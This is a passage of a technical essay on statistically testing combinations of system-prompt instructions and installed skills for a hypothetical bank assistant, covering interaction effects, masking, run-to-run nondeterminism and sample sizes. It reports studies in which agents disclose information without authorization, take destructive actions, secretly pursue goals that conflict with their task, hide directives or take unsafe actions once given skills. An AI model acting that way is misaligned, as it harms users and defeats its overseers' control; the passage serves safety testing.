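AB + AC + BC + ABC

and only the last term requires all three. For GPT-4o-mini, the published figures are enough to separate the terms on average. The paper gives the average result for each format and enough single results to work out, by subtraction, the average for prompts with exactly two constraints. The pairwise terms come to between −7.6 and −7.8 points, which leaves approximately nothing for the three-way term. Some individual combinations may still have three-way interactions that cancel out in the average. But on the whole, these are interactions between pairs, which a pairwise array is designed to include.

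Even the pairwise effect is uncertain, because it depends heavily on the unconstrained result, which is added twice in each residual after the three single-constraint results are subtracted. If GPT-4o-mini had solved five more of the 164 problems without constraints, perhaps because of slightly different wording, all eight residuals would have risen by about six points and their average would have been −1.5. Because the eight negative residuals share this result, they are not independent evidence of the effect. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between GPT-4o-mini's best single constraint and its worst triple combination, but picking the best and the worst exaggerates the difference.

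The experiment also shows that a setting's effect on its own can differ from its average effect across combinations of other settings. JSON alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.5 points, from 73.8% to 79.3%. Averaged over all personas and levels of urgency, however, prompts with JSON scored 2.7 points lower than prompts with free format. A bank that tests each instruction on its own measures only the effect in isolation, but its customers will encounter that instruction together with all the others.

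### Reversals behind a good fit

An additive model can fit well on average and still be wrong about a particular combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require looking things up, the sum of the five separate effects explained 91.6% of the variance in a small Llama model's scores. Adding terms for all ten pairs raised this to 93.7% but lowered the share explained for combinations left out of the fit from 87.2% to 74.8%. The model with pair terms had to estimate 16 numbers from 32 scores, and those terms were mostly fitting noise.

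The additive model did well largely because one component dominated, so its success is not a strong argument for ignoring interactions. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them, and any model that includes this difference explains most of the variance. Among agents with tools, the effect of reflection depended on the other components. Over ten repetitions, adding reflection to tools alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, while adding it to tools and structured reasoning left the score about the same, going from 0.215 to 0.220. The differences between combinations almost disappeared in Claude Haiku 4.5, so they may matter less in stronger models.

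The bank could be misled in the same way. If connecting the transfer tool explains most of the variation in mistaken transfers, the bank can learn little from a 90% fit about whether the confirmation rule works under each persona.

Some reversals are large. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The system prompt told the model to prioritize either accuracy or the user's satisfaction. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure, such as insults or a demand for obedience, so there were 32 versions in total. They analyzed the results in log-odds.

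In three open Qwen3 models, the effects of the system prompt and the kinds of pressure were close to additive, with no statistically significant interactions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was different. One kind of pressure, an instruction to accept the user's description of reality and ignore outside facts, had no significant effect on average on whether Gemini gave in. But the fitted values imply that it raised the log-odds of giving in by about 1.3 under the accuracy prompt and lowered them by about 0.9 under the satisfaction prompt. A tester who looked only at the average would have dropped this setting from the table.

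A pairwise array would include both of these combinations. But the analysis doesn't show whether testing pairs is enough, because An and colleagues included only interactions between the system prompt and each kind of pressure. They left out interactions among the four kinds of pressure and all interactions of three or more settings.

### Experiments on harmful behavior

The bank cares most about refusals and harmful actions, but no published experiment appears to have measured either one on the newest models under every combination of a full set of operator instructions. The study that found shifts in the refusal criterion tested the priorities in the system prompt one at a time.

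Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Workerville*. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, act as agents in a simulated workplace with 210 tasks. They varied three influences on each agent: the user as its supervisor, messages from other agents as its coworkers, and its long-term memory. Each influence could be protective, neutral or adverse, and they tested 16 of the 27 combinations. Judge models recorded whether the agent disclosed information without authorization, carried out destructive operations or did the work badly.

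With no adverse influence, the agents disclosed information in 16.5% of the runs that offered the opportunity. The rate was 60.1% with two adverse influences, but fell to 50.3% with all three. If each one raised the log-odds of disclosure by the same amount, the rate with three would be about 81%, based on the rates with none and two. For each of the three kinds of harm, every pair of adverse influences was worse than the full set. Luo and colleagues suggest that additional pressure in the same direction may become redundant or create conflict, but they didn't test this explanation.

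This is masking, in the sense that a third adverse influence hides part of the harm from the other two. In this workplace, a test with every setting at its harmful value, which is an obvious remedy for the problem with 20 small effects, would have missed the worst case. A tester also could not rely on labels such as "protective". When Luo and colleagues added a supportive supervisor and protective coworkers to an adverse memory, the rate of harmful behavior rose by 14.5 points overall and increased in all six models.

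The adverse supervisor sometimes asked for the harmful act directly, so the experiment partly measures obedience. An operator's instructions about tone or topics will usually push the model less hard, so their effects may add up further before they reach a ceiling.

In other experiments, one setting has a larger effect than the rest. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an agent had a long-term goal of its own and whether it was under pressure to succeed, then measured how often it secretly worked toward aims that conflicted with its task. With both settings off, the rate was 22% to 32%. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 points, while a goal alone brought the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models with published figures. Adding pressure to a goal made little difference.

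A single-setting test would have found this problem. The rates are probably too high, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had misbehaved. Their automatic judge also missed no cases, and its accuracy and precision were both exactly 83.03%. This is possible only if it flagged every run in the validation sample, even those without misbehavior. The models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old.

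Interactions measured on one model may not carry over to another. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of situations that differ only in one fact, which makes a proposed action safe or unsafe. They measured how much less often a model took the action when it was unsafe. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint instead of as the next step in the work raised this difference by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models. But the interaction between how the choice was presented and the range of available actions varied in size and direction across models. The bank therefore can't rely on a study of a different model to choose the strength of its array.

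### Two meanings of "low-order"

A covering array relies on failures having small triggers, but behavior that is low-order in the statistician's sense can still have large ones. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured order in the statistician's sense, and found that single choices and pairs of choices accounted for nearly all the variance in their experiment with pairs of animals. The 20 small effects are the extreme case, since they are purely first-order in log-odds, yet under a 5% limit the smallest trigger has eleven values.

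Low order in the statistician's sense is still useful, because it lets a tester predict how configurations will perform without running them. An additive model of the bank's ten settings has only 11 unknowns, a baseline and ten effects. After estimating them, the bank can calculate the log-odds of a failure for all 1,024 configurations and run the ones with the highest. Including every pair raises the number of unknowns to 56, and including every triple as well raises it to 176. The pairwise array has only six tests, too few to determine even 11 unknowns, so an array can cover every pair of settings and still be too small to measure their effects.

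Such predictions are only as accurate as the model's fit in the part of the table that matters. For irrelevant text, the additive model still worked fairly well far beyond the random versions Boix-Adsera and Tessler used to build it. For the agents in the simulated workplace, simple addition would have overestimated the harm from three adverse influences and identified the wrong worst case.

A high share of explained variance doesn't show that testing pairs is enough either, because variance is an average over all configurations. Suppose single settings and pairs explain 96.8% of the variance in the log-odds of failure among the bank's 1,024 configurations. The remaining 3.2% could come from small deviations everywhere, or from one configuration whose log-odds are almost six standard deviations higher than predicted. If the standard deviation is 1 and that configuration's predicted failure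 rate is 0.7%, it would fail about 70% of the time.

In research on how networks process prompts, Qin and colleagues define an interaction as an effect that appears only when all the words in a group are present. They cite a proof that only a small fraction of the possible groups have a noticeable effect. Those few groups could still be large, and a covering array guarantees coverage only of small ones.

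The original idea that a few settings together trigger a failure fits the bank's tools better than the sentences in its prompt. The assistant can't move money unless setting B connects the transfer tool, whatever the prompt contains. Account access and transfers without a confirmation step can therefore form such a trigger, and an array of strength 3 is sure to include it. The persona, the short replies and the other sentences then make the mistake more or less likely within that combination. Their effects may be small and add up, so covering every triple doesn't limit how often the assistant will make the mistake when several of them make it more likely.

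## Checking whether safe parts stay safe in combination

If a covering array is strong enough, the dangerous combination is sure to appear in one of the tests, but the bank learns about it only if that test fails. The assumption that the test will fail is called persistent failure. Since an assistant's replies vary at random, the assumption has to mean that a faulty combination pushes the failure rate above the bank's limit in every configuration that contains it.

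Testers need to assume persistence to conclude that a passing test clears all 45 pairs of values in its row. Without persistence, the test would clear only the configuration that the bank ran. To clear account access together with transfers, the bank would have to try that pair with all 2^8 = 256 combinations of the other eight settings.

### Working back from failed tests

Persistence also helps a tester find the cause of a failure. Suppose the assistant fails whenever A (accounts) and B (transfers) are both on, and never otherwise. Tests 1 and 2 then fail and the other four pass. If a single pair causes the failures, it must appear in both failed tests and in none of the others. Any two of A, B, C and D switched on would fit, which makes six possible pairs, and the bank can't tell from the table which one is the cause.

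Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary introduced locating and detecting arrays in 2008 to solve this problem. For a combination T, let ρ(T) be the set of tests that contain it. If T₁ to T_d are the faulty combinations and their failures are persistent, the failed tests are exactly

ρ(T₁) ∪ ρ(T₂) ∪ … ∪ ρ(T_d)

An array is (d, t)-locating if any two different sets of d faulty combinations, each of t values, cause different sets of tests to fail. It is (d, t)-detecting if, for any d faulty combinations, every other combination of t values appears in at least one test that contains none of the faulty ones. With a locating array, the tester may have to compare the results with every possible set of d faults. A detecting array is easier to use because the tester can cross out every combination that appears in a passed test, leaving only the faulty ones.

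These arrays need more tests, though sometimes not many more. Yilmaz, Fouché and colleagues give a rule for a closely related design, the error locating array, in *Moving Forward with Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. If every setting has a safe value, meaning one that is part of no fault, an ordinary covering array of strength t + d can locate up to d faulty combinations of t values. To locate one faulty pair, the bank would need an array of strength 3, which takes 13 tests instead of six. For example, such an array has a test with A and C on but B off. That test passes, so A and C together are not the cause.

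### A faulty pair that passes

All of this reasoning goes wrong if another setting can hide the failure. Take three of the bank's instructions: F permits the assistant to discuss investments, H tells it to trust what customers say about their occupation, and I tells it to decline any topic other than banking. Suppose that with F and H on, the assistant recommends products reserved for professional investors to anyone who claims to be one. With I on as well, it treats investments as off-topic and declines. Four tests cover every pair:

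| Test | F | H | I | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | pass |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | pass |

F and H are both on only in test 1, where I is also on and masks the failure. All four tests pass, so the bank concludes that F and H are safe together and approves all eight configurations, including the one with F and H on and I off, which fails.

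Running the other four configurations would expose the mistake. The configuration with F and H on and I off would fail, yet each of its three pairs also appears in a passed test, so no single pair could explain the failure. The bank could then infer that the failure needs more than two values or, equivalently, that something is masking it.

Each additional masking instruction makes the failure harder to find. If any one of three other instructions can hide a failure caused by A and B, only 32 of the 256 configurations with both on will fail. The failure then depends on five settings, with A and B on and the other three off. A covering array needs strength 5 to guarantee that it includes this combination, which requires at least 2^5 = 32 tests.

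### Masking in a database system

Masking also occurs in ordinary software. Yilmaz and colleagues give the example of a help option that makes a program print a menu and exit, so the other options in that test have no effect. Dumlu's thesis, *Feedback Driven Adaptive Combinatorial Testing* (2011), measured the effect of masking by applying a pairwise array of 20 configurations to the database system MySQL, with 23 options and 738 test cases. An outdated encryption option kept 11 of the 20 configurations from compiling, so no test case could run on them. Other test cases skipped themselves in configurations that lacked a feature they needed. As a result, the array left untested 55% of the valid combinations of a pair of option values and a test case (525,149 of 961,795).

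One failure also hid another. Two options conflicted, but all except one of the configurations with both had already failed because of the encryption option. The conflict could be identified only in the next round, after Dumlu's software had ruled out the first cause and generated replacement configurations. After ten rounds and 182 configurations, the number of untested combinations had fallen by 66%, and the number of distinct errors found had risen from 96 to 118. Dumlu notes that the count may exaggerate the practical benefit, because developers who know why a test case skips can plan around it. *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues, 2014) also concludes from two widely used systems that masking occurs in practice.

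The bank can't simply adopt this procedure, because the procedure checks for masking only in tests that failed or didn't run, and counts every combination in a passed test as tested. In the investment example, the test passes despite the masking. The bank would have to notice that the assistant declined the question and never reached the point where it might have given the bad advice.

### Instructions that change one another

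Dumlu points out that covering-array methods generally assume that no unknown combination of options cancels another. In a system prompt, any sentence can cancel or qualify any other. A request for short replies may lead the assistant to drop the confirmation question. An instruction to trust customers about their occupation may lead it to skip confirmation for someone who claims to work at the bank. Adding a sentence can therefore create a failure as easily as it can fix one, even if the sentence is meant as a safeguard, as in the simulated workplace.

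If two sentences conflict, their order might also decide which one the model follows. Ordinary covering arrays don't account for order, but sequence-covering arrays include every order of any t items. For pairs, this takes only two tests, because a list of the sentences and its reverse together contain every pair in both orders.

A company that tests its prompts extensively can still miss a harmful combination. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, and weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Engineers later ran broader ablations, comparing versions of the prompt with parts removed, and found a 3% drop in quality for two models. Anthropic attributes the drop to the instruction "in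 combination with other prompt changes" and withdrew the instruction on April 20. The 3% figure measures code quality, not safety, and doesn't separate the effect of the word limits alone from that of combining them with other changes. But the instruction closely resembles the bank's setting E, which looks like one of the safest in the table.

Lists of things not to do can also lower the quality of the latest models' work, according to the developer Simon Willison's report on a July 2026 talk with the Claude Code team. He adds that the team had recently cut its system prompt by 80%.

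### The joint effect of harm and misfit

To measure how two properties of a prompt combine, an experimenter has to test each alone, both together and neither. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) did this with two properties of a single instruction. Each system prompt gave a model an expert role and a directive that it was not to mention. The directive was either harmful or harmless, and it either fitted the role or didn't. One harmful directive that fitted told a model in the role of a senior Python developer to recommend storing passwords as plain text. A second model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that a hidden directive was at work. The table gives the average ratings for two models.

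| Directive | Qwen3-14B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, fits the role | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Harmless, doesn't fit | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| Harmful, fits the role | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Harmful, doesn't fit | 79.0 | 85.5 |

For Qwen3-14B, misfit alone raised the suspicion rating by 20.8 points and harm alone raised it by 17.5. If the effects were additive, the two together would have produced a rating of 88.8, but the actual rating was 9.8 points lower. For GLM-5.1, the additive prediction was 106.3, which is above the scale's maximum, and the actual rating was 20.8 points lower. The maximum explains part of the shortfall but probably not all of it. Treating the ratings as probabilities and adding the effects in log-odds gives predictions of about 84 for Qwen3-14B and 92.5 for GLM-5.1, both still above the actual ratings.

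The two properties interact, but neither masks the other. Each raised suspicion with or without the other, and the combination produced the highest rating in both models. A tester who knew only the separate effects would have overestimated the joint effect but predicted its direction correctly.

The harmful directives in the table's third row were much milder than those in the fourth, which weakens the comparison. Independent judges gave harmful directives an average harm rating of 22.7 when they fit the role (third row) and 72.1 when they didn't (fourth row). If the directives had been equally harmful, the effect of harm alone might have been larger, and so might the shortfall.

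### What two installed skills make possible

Installing a skill gives an AI agent a whole reusable package of instructions at once, sometimes with code, for example to read expense reports or send messages. Public registries offer thousands of skills, and security scanners mostly check them one at a time. Wang, Qian and colleagues checked pairs in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026). They downloaded 1,520 skills from the registry ClawHub and used a program to search each one for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They then listed ten forbidden combinations, including reading files and sending data, which together could let an agent send private files to a stranger.

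Each of 651 skills contained no forbidden combination on its own. These skills form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 (22.25%). Many were false alarms, since the search can match even a phrase such as "no API keys needed". A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. A person then judged a sample of 200 hits with the help of two language models. After weighting by how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2% of the hits were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

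This is a share of flagged hits, not of all pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate the share of pairs at about 4%, assuming that hits from the same pair tend to be real or false together. Both figures depend on few cases. File reading combined with network access accounts for 43% of the hits, but the sample included only 20 of these, of which two were real. If two more had been real, the overall share would have been about four points higher. The person also saw the models' verdicts before deciding, and upheld all 159 on which the two models agreed.

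The assumption of persistent failure holds for the question of whether a set of skills gives an agent a forbidden combination of capabilities. If all skills share one agent, installing another never removes a capability, so any set that contains a forbidden pair of skills is also forbidden. Checking pairs is enough to find every forbidden set of individually acceptable skills, because each forbidden combination of three capabilities contains a forbidden combination of two. An operator doesn't need a covering array, because a program can list the capabilities of the whole set and look for forbidden combinations. Wang and colleagues' program does this in less than a millisecond per installation. The result depends on the accuracy of the capability labels, and the program doesn't test whether a model will use the capabilities it has.

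### What an agent does with them

Wang and colleagues asked models to download a script from the internet and run it. With the same three pairs of skills installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine runs. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight runs and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The results of installing a pair of skills that makes an attack possible can therefore differ greatly between models.

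Then they kept the request fixed and varied the skills, using six models from other companies with three runs each.

| Skills in the system prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed. Either skill alone prevented five or six of the failures, but adding the second made no further difference. If their effects had been additive, compliance with both installed would have fallen to 6 of 18. The numbers are small, and the test counted written agreement because these models had no tools to run. Still, a test suite that always installed at least one skill would have missed the worst case.

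Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that skills describing harmless procedures can make agents more likely to act unsafely. They gave agents harmful requests with and without such skills, and kept the model, system prompt, tools and permissions the same. In one example, an agent that refused to microwave a cellphone when it had no skill did so when given one, despite recognizing the danger. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills raised the average share of runs with an unsafe action from 43.1% to 53.4%. They also raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, so operators have a good reason to install them.

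Zhang and colleagues also compared individual requests. Their totals match the results for one of the five models, Qwen3-30B.

| Benchmark | Safe runs that became unsafe | Unsafe runs that became safe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 28 of 43 | 5 of 107 |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 14 of 78 | 6 of 23 |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 8 of 30 | 0 of 35 |
| Total | 50 of 151 | 11 of 165 |

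Repeating the runs would produce some of these changes by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many in one direction as in the other. The split of 50 to 11 is far too lopsided for chance to explain, although chance could explain AgentHarm's 14 to 6. A tester who checked only whether the agent achieved the harmful goal would have missed 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs.

The tools and permissions stayed the same, so the skills can't have given the agents new access. They changed how the agents used the access they had, partly by supplying workable steps. With skills drawn at random from the same collection, the average unsafe rate was 43.4%, practically the same as without skills. Irrelevant text of the same length lowered it to 39.1%. This may reconcile the two studies, because the skills in the other experiment came from a notes program and other everyday utilities. They had little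 to do with downloading and running a script, so they may have worked more like irrelevant text than like instructions for the task.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the skills to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-30B's runs that contained an unsafe action.

| Text supplied | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
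| Full skills | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| Skills without the steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |
| Skills without the descriptions | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |

Removing the steps lowered the rate on all three benchmarks, and on two of them to below the level without skills. Removing the descriptions lowered it on two but raised it on AgentHarm, where the descriptions may have been masking some of the harm from the steps. That increase was only five of 101 requests, so it is weak evidence by itself.

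The bank needs a different check for each of these two kinds of risk. It can list what a set of skills makes reachable before running any conversations, and a forbidden pair stays forbidden when another skill is added. But passing tests on each skill or each pair doesn't show how the assistant will respond to a harmful request when all the skills are installed. The bank has to test harmful requests with the complete set it plans to use, and again without the skills to see what they changed.

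Checking each action before it happens reduces the second risk without removing the skills. Zhang and colleagues added a checker that could block a proposed tool call and end the run. With skills installed, the checker cut the unsafe rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on SafeAgentBench, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. Installing the skills raised the unsafe rate on these three benchmarks by 15.4, 7.9 and 12.4 percentage points without the checker, and by 5.3, 0.0 and 3.1 points with it. The checker also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points.

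## Running each configuration often enough to estimate a failure rate

A combination of instructions counts as faulty if it pushes the assistant's failure rate above the bank's limit, and a single run can't measure that rate. Covering arrays come from a field where one run per row is enough. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, says that test runs are typically deterministic and that repeating them is "wasteful because they yield identical results".

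A single pass gives the bank little evidence that a configuration works. Suppose the assistant mishandles 2% of conversations under one row of the table. One run of that row has a 2% chance of catching the problem, and ten runs have a 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18% chance. The bank needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Why the same test gives different replies

Most of the variation between runs comes from deliberate random sampling. The network gives each possible next token a score s, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores two points higher, the software picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

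Servers often return different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

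The difference comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference determines which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may diverge from there.

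Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), common server programs have begun to adopt such methods. But the problem persists. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) lists regression tests and judge models among the uses that wrongly rely on repeatable output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of processors can also change replies at temperature 0.

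According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the random sampling, but removing the numerical differences also requires a server whose results don't depend on the batch. Those differences matter above temperature 0 too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

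Batching seldom changes whether a model refuses. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. In three small models, 0.51% of the safety verdicts changed. A manual check found that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. The other 46 came from the automatic scoring, for example when a model refused in different words. Across 15 models, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

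*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found much more variation. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model classified the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 5% and 12% of the requests received more than one verdict at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. The figures at temperature 0 probably overstate the models' own inconsistency, because some verdicts may be borderline. Larsen attributes at least 9 of one model's 81 changes to the judge alone.

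If the bank runs its assistant at temperature 0 on a server that removes batch effects, repeating an identical test is a waste. Otherwise, the bank has to repeat each test to estimate how often it fails.

### How many clean runs a limit requires

Let p be the failure rate of one configuration, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the bank needs enough clean runs that this chance would be at most 5% if the rate were p:

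(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 runs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same numbers and traces the method to a 1983 medical statistics paper. That paper's "rule of three" approximates the upper limit as 3/n after n clean runs.

The bank has six rows, so a 1% upper bound on each row's failure rate takes 6 × 299 = 1,794 runs. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 26% if the rows are independent. For 95% confidence in all six bounds jointly, the bank can allow each row an error probability of 0.05/6 instead of 0.05, which raises the number of runs to 477 per row. This correction is valid even if the bank uses the same conversations in every row.

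| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs per row | All six rows | Per row, if all six bounds must hold | All six rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 894 | 237 | 1,422 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,794 | 477 | 2,862 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17,970 | 4,786 | 28,716 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 179,736 | 47,873 | 287,238 |

The array still saves a lot of work, since running all 1,024 configurations 299 times each would take 306,176 runs. But the bank now has to plan for 1,794 runs of the array's six configurations, instead of six tests.

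Requiring zero failures can also reject a good assistant. If the true failure rate is 0.1% in every row, a tenth of the 1% limit, each row still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. Across six independent rows, the chance that at least one row has a failure is 83%. The bank can allow a few failures if it runs more conversations. One failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, also supports a limit of 1% with 95% confidence. The bank has to choose the allowed number before it looks at the results.

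For mistaken transfers, even 0.1% may be far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes safety evaluations in which 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure. By the formula above, this shows only that the rate is below about 0.15%, not whether fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) made the failure rarer. The paper's method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the token scores, which makes the failure common enough to count, and then estimates the rare rates from the failures sampled from the altered model. This requires access to the scores, which a bank that rents its model may not have. It also depends on a relationship holding between the altered and original models.

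### What a row's rate says about its pairs

A bound on a row's failure rate applies only to that row's complete configuration. In the bank's table, test 3 is the only row with account access on and transfers off. If 299 runs of test 3 are all clean, the bank can say that this configuration fails less than 1% of the time. The same pair of settings also occurs in 255 other configurations, so the bank can rule out the pair as a cause of failure only by assuming persistent failure. More runs of test 3 provide no evidence for that assumption.

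A bad result is equally hard to attribute to particular settings. If test 3 fails 3% of the time, one pair of settings may cause all the failures, or all ten settings may each contribute a little, so the 3% is the failure rate of the whole test and not of any one pair.

If the bank pools 50 clean runs from each of the six rows, it has 300 in total and can conclude that the average failure rate over the six configurations is below 1%, even if their rates differ. For any single row, it can conclude only that the rate is below 5.8%. The average over the six rows also isn't the average over all 1,024 configurations, because the array's software chose the rows to cover pairs, without regard to how often anyone will use them.

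A pooled result is enough for the bank in two situations. The first is when the bank wants the average failure rate over a known mix of configurations. If it draws a configuration and a conversation at random from the deployment distribution for each run, 299 runs without a failure bound the average failure rate in use below 1%. This doesn't require a covering array, but a rare configuration can still fail much more often than the average.

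Pooling also works when the settings that differ between the rows don't affect the failure in question. Suppose the bank is worried about misquoted help pages, which can occur only with search (G) on, as in tests 1, 3 and 6. If the other nine settings have no influence, 100 clean runs in each of those rows count as 300 runs of one system. Checking this assumption takes more data than pooling would save. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts in each group, whether the groups are two configurations or two versions of a system.

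### New conversations or the same ones again

The formula requires independent runs, and repeating a conversation often doesn't provide them. Suppose two assistants both fail 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of failing in any conversation, while the second fails every time in 1% of conversations and never in the rest. If the bank runs each of its 200 conversations once, it has a 13% chance of missing the first assistant's failures and the same chance of missing the second's. If it runs each conversation ten times, it is almost certain to catch the first assistant's failures but still has a 13% chance of missing the second's, because the extra runs only repeat the same 200 conversations.

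Real models lie somewhere in between. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 runs received the same verdict. Of 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. An average failure rate doesn't show such differences. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports average failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1 over 100 runs of each prompt. Broadwater takes the failures at temperature 0 as a sign of random behavior, but the average would be the same if 5.5% of the prompts failed every time and the rest never failed.

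Kaur applies a standard correction for repeated or closely related prompts. With m runs per conversation, the number of runs shrinks to an effective number:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same conversation. If the bank runs 200 conversations ten times each, its 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,050 independent runs when ρ is 0.1 and about 360 when ρ is 0.5. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against using the effective number in the exact bound.

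Reports often don't make clear which kind of run they count. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reported harmful cases for four of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 replies, but the card didn't report how many of those replies were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful cases, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of replies that are harmful.

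*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. With enough repeated runs, the bank can estimate the failure rate on its 200 conversations as precisely as it likes. An estimate of the failure rate on all similar conversations also depends on which 200 the bank chose, and only new conversations reduce that uncertainty.

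The bank therefore needs 299 different conversations, all without a failure, to support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for its customers. Its existing 200, run once each without a failure, support a limit of 1.5%. The test conversations also have to resemble what customers write, because a clean result on one kind of conversation doesn't limit the failure rate on another. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Repeating a single conversation is useful for other purposes, such as estimating what happens when a hostile user keeps retrying the same request.

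### When the judge makes mistakes

At these sample sizes, the bank will probably use a model to judge the replies, and when failures are rare, even a good judge can produce a misleading failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge flags 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of good conversations (its specificity). It will flag 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 good conversations. The apparent failure rate is then 2.88%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

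Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical screening. Applied to failures, it is

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

where f is the share of conversations that the judge flags, s is its sensitivity and c its specificity. In the example, (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) gives back 1%.

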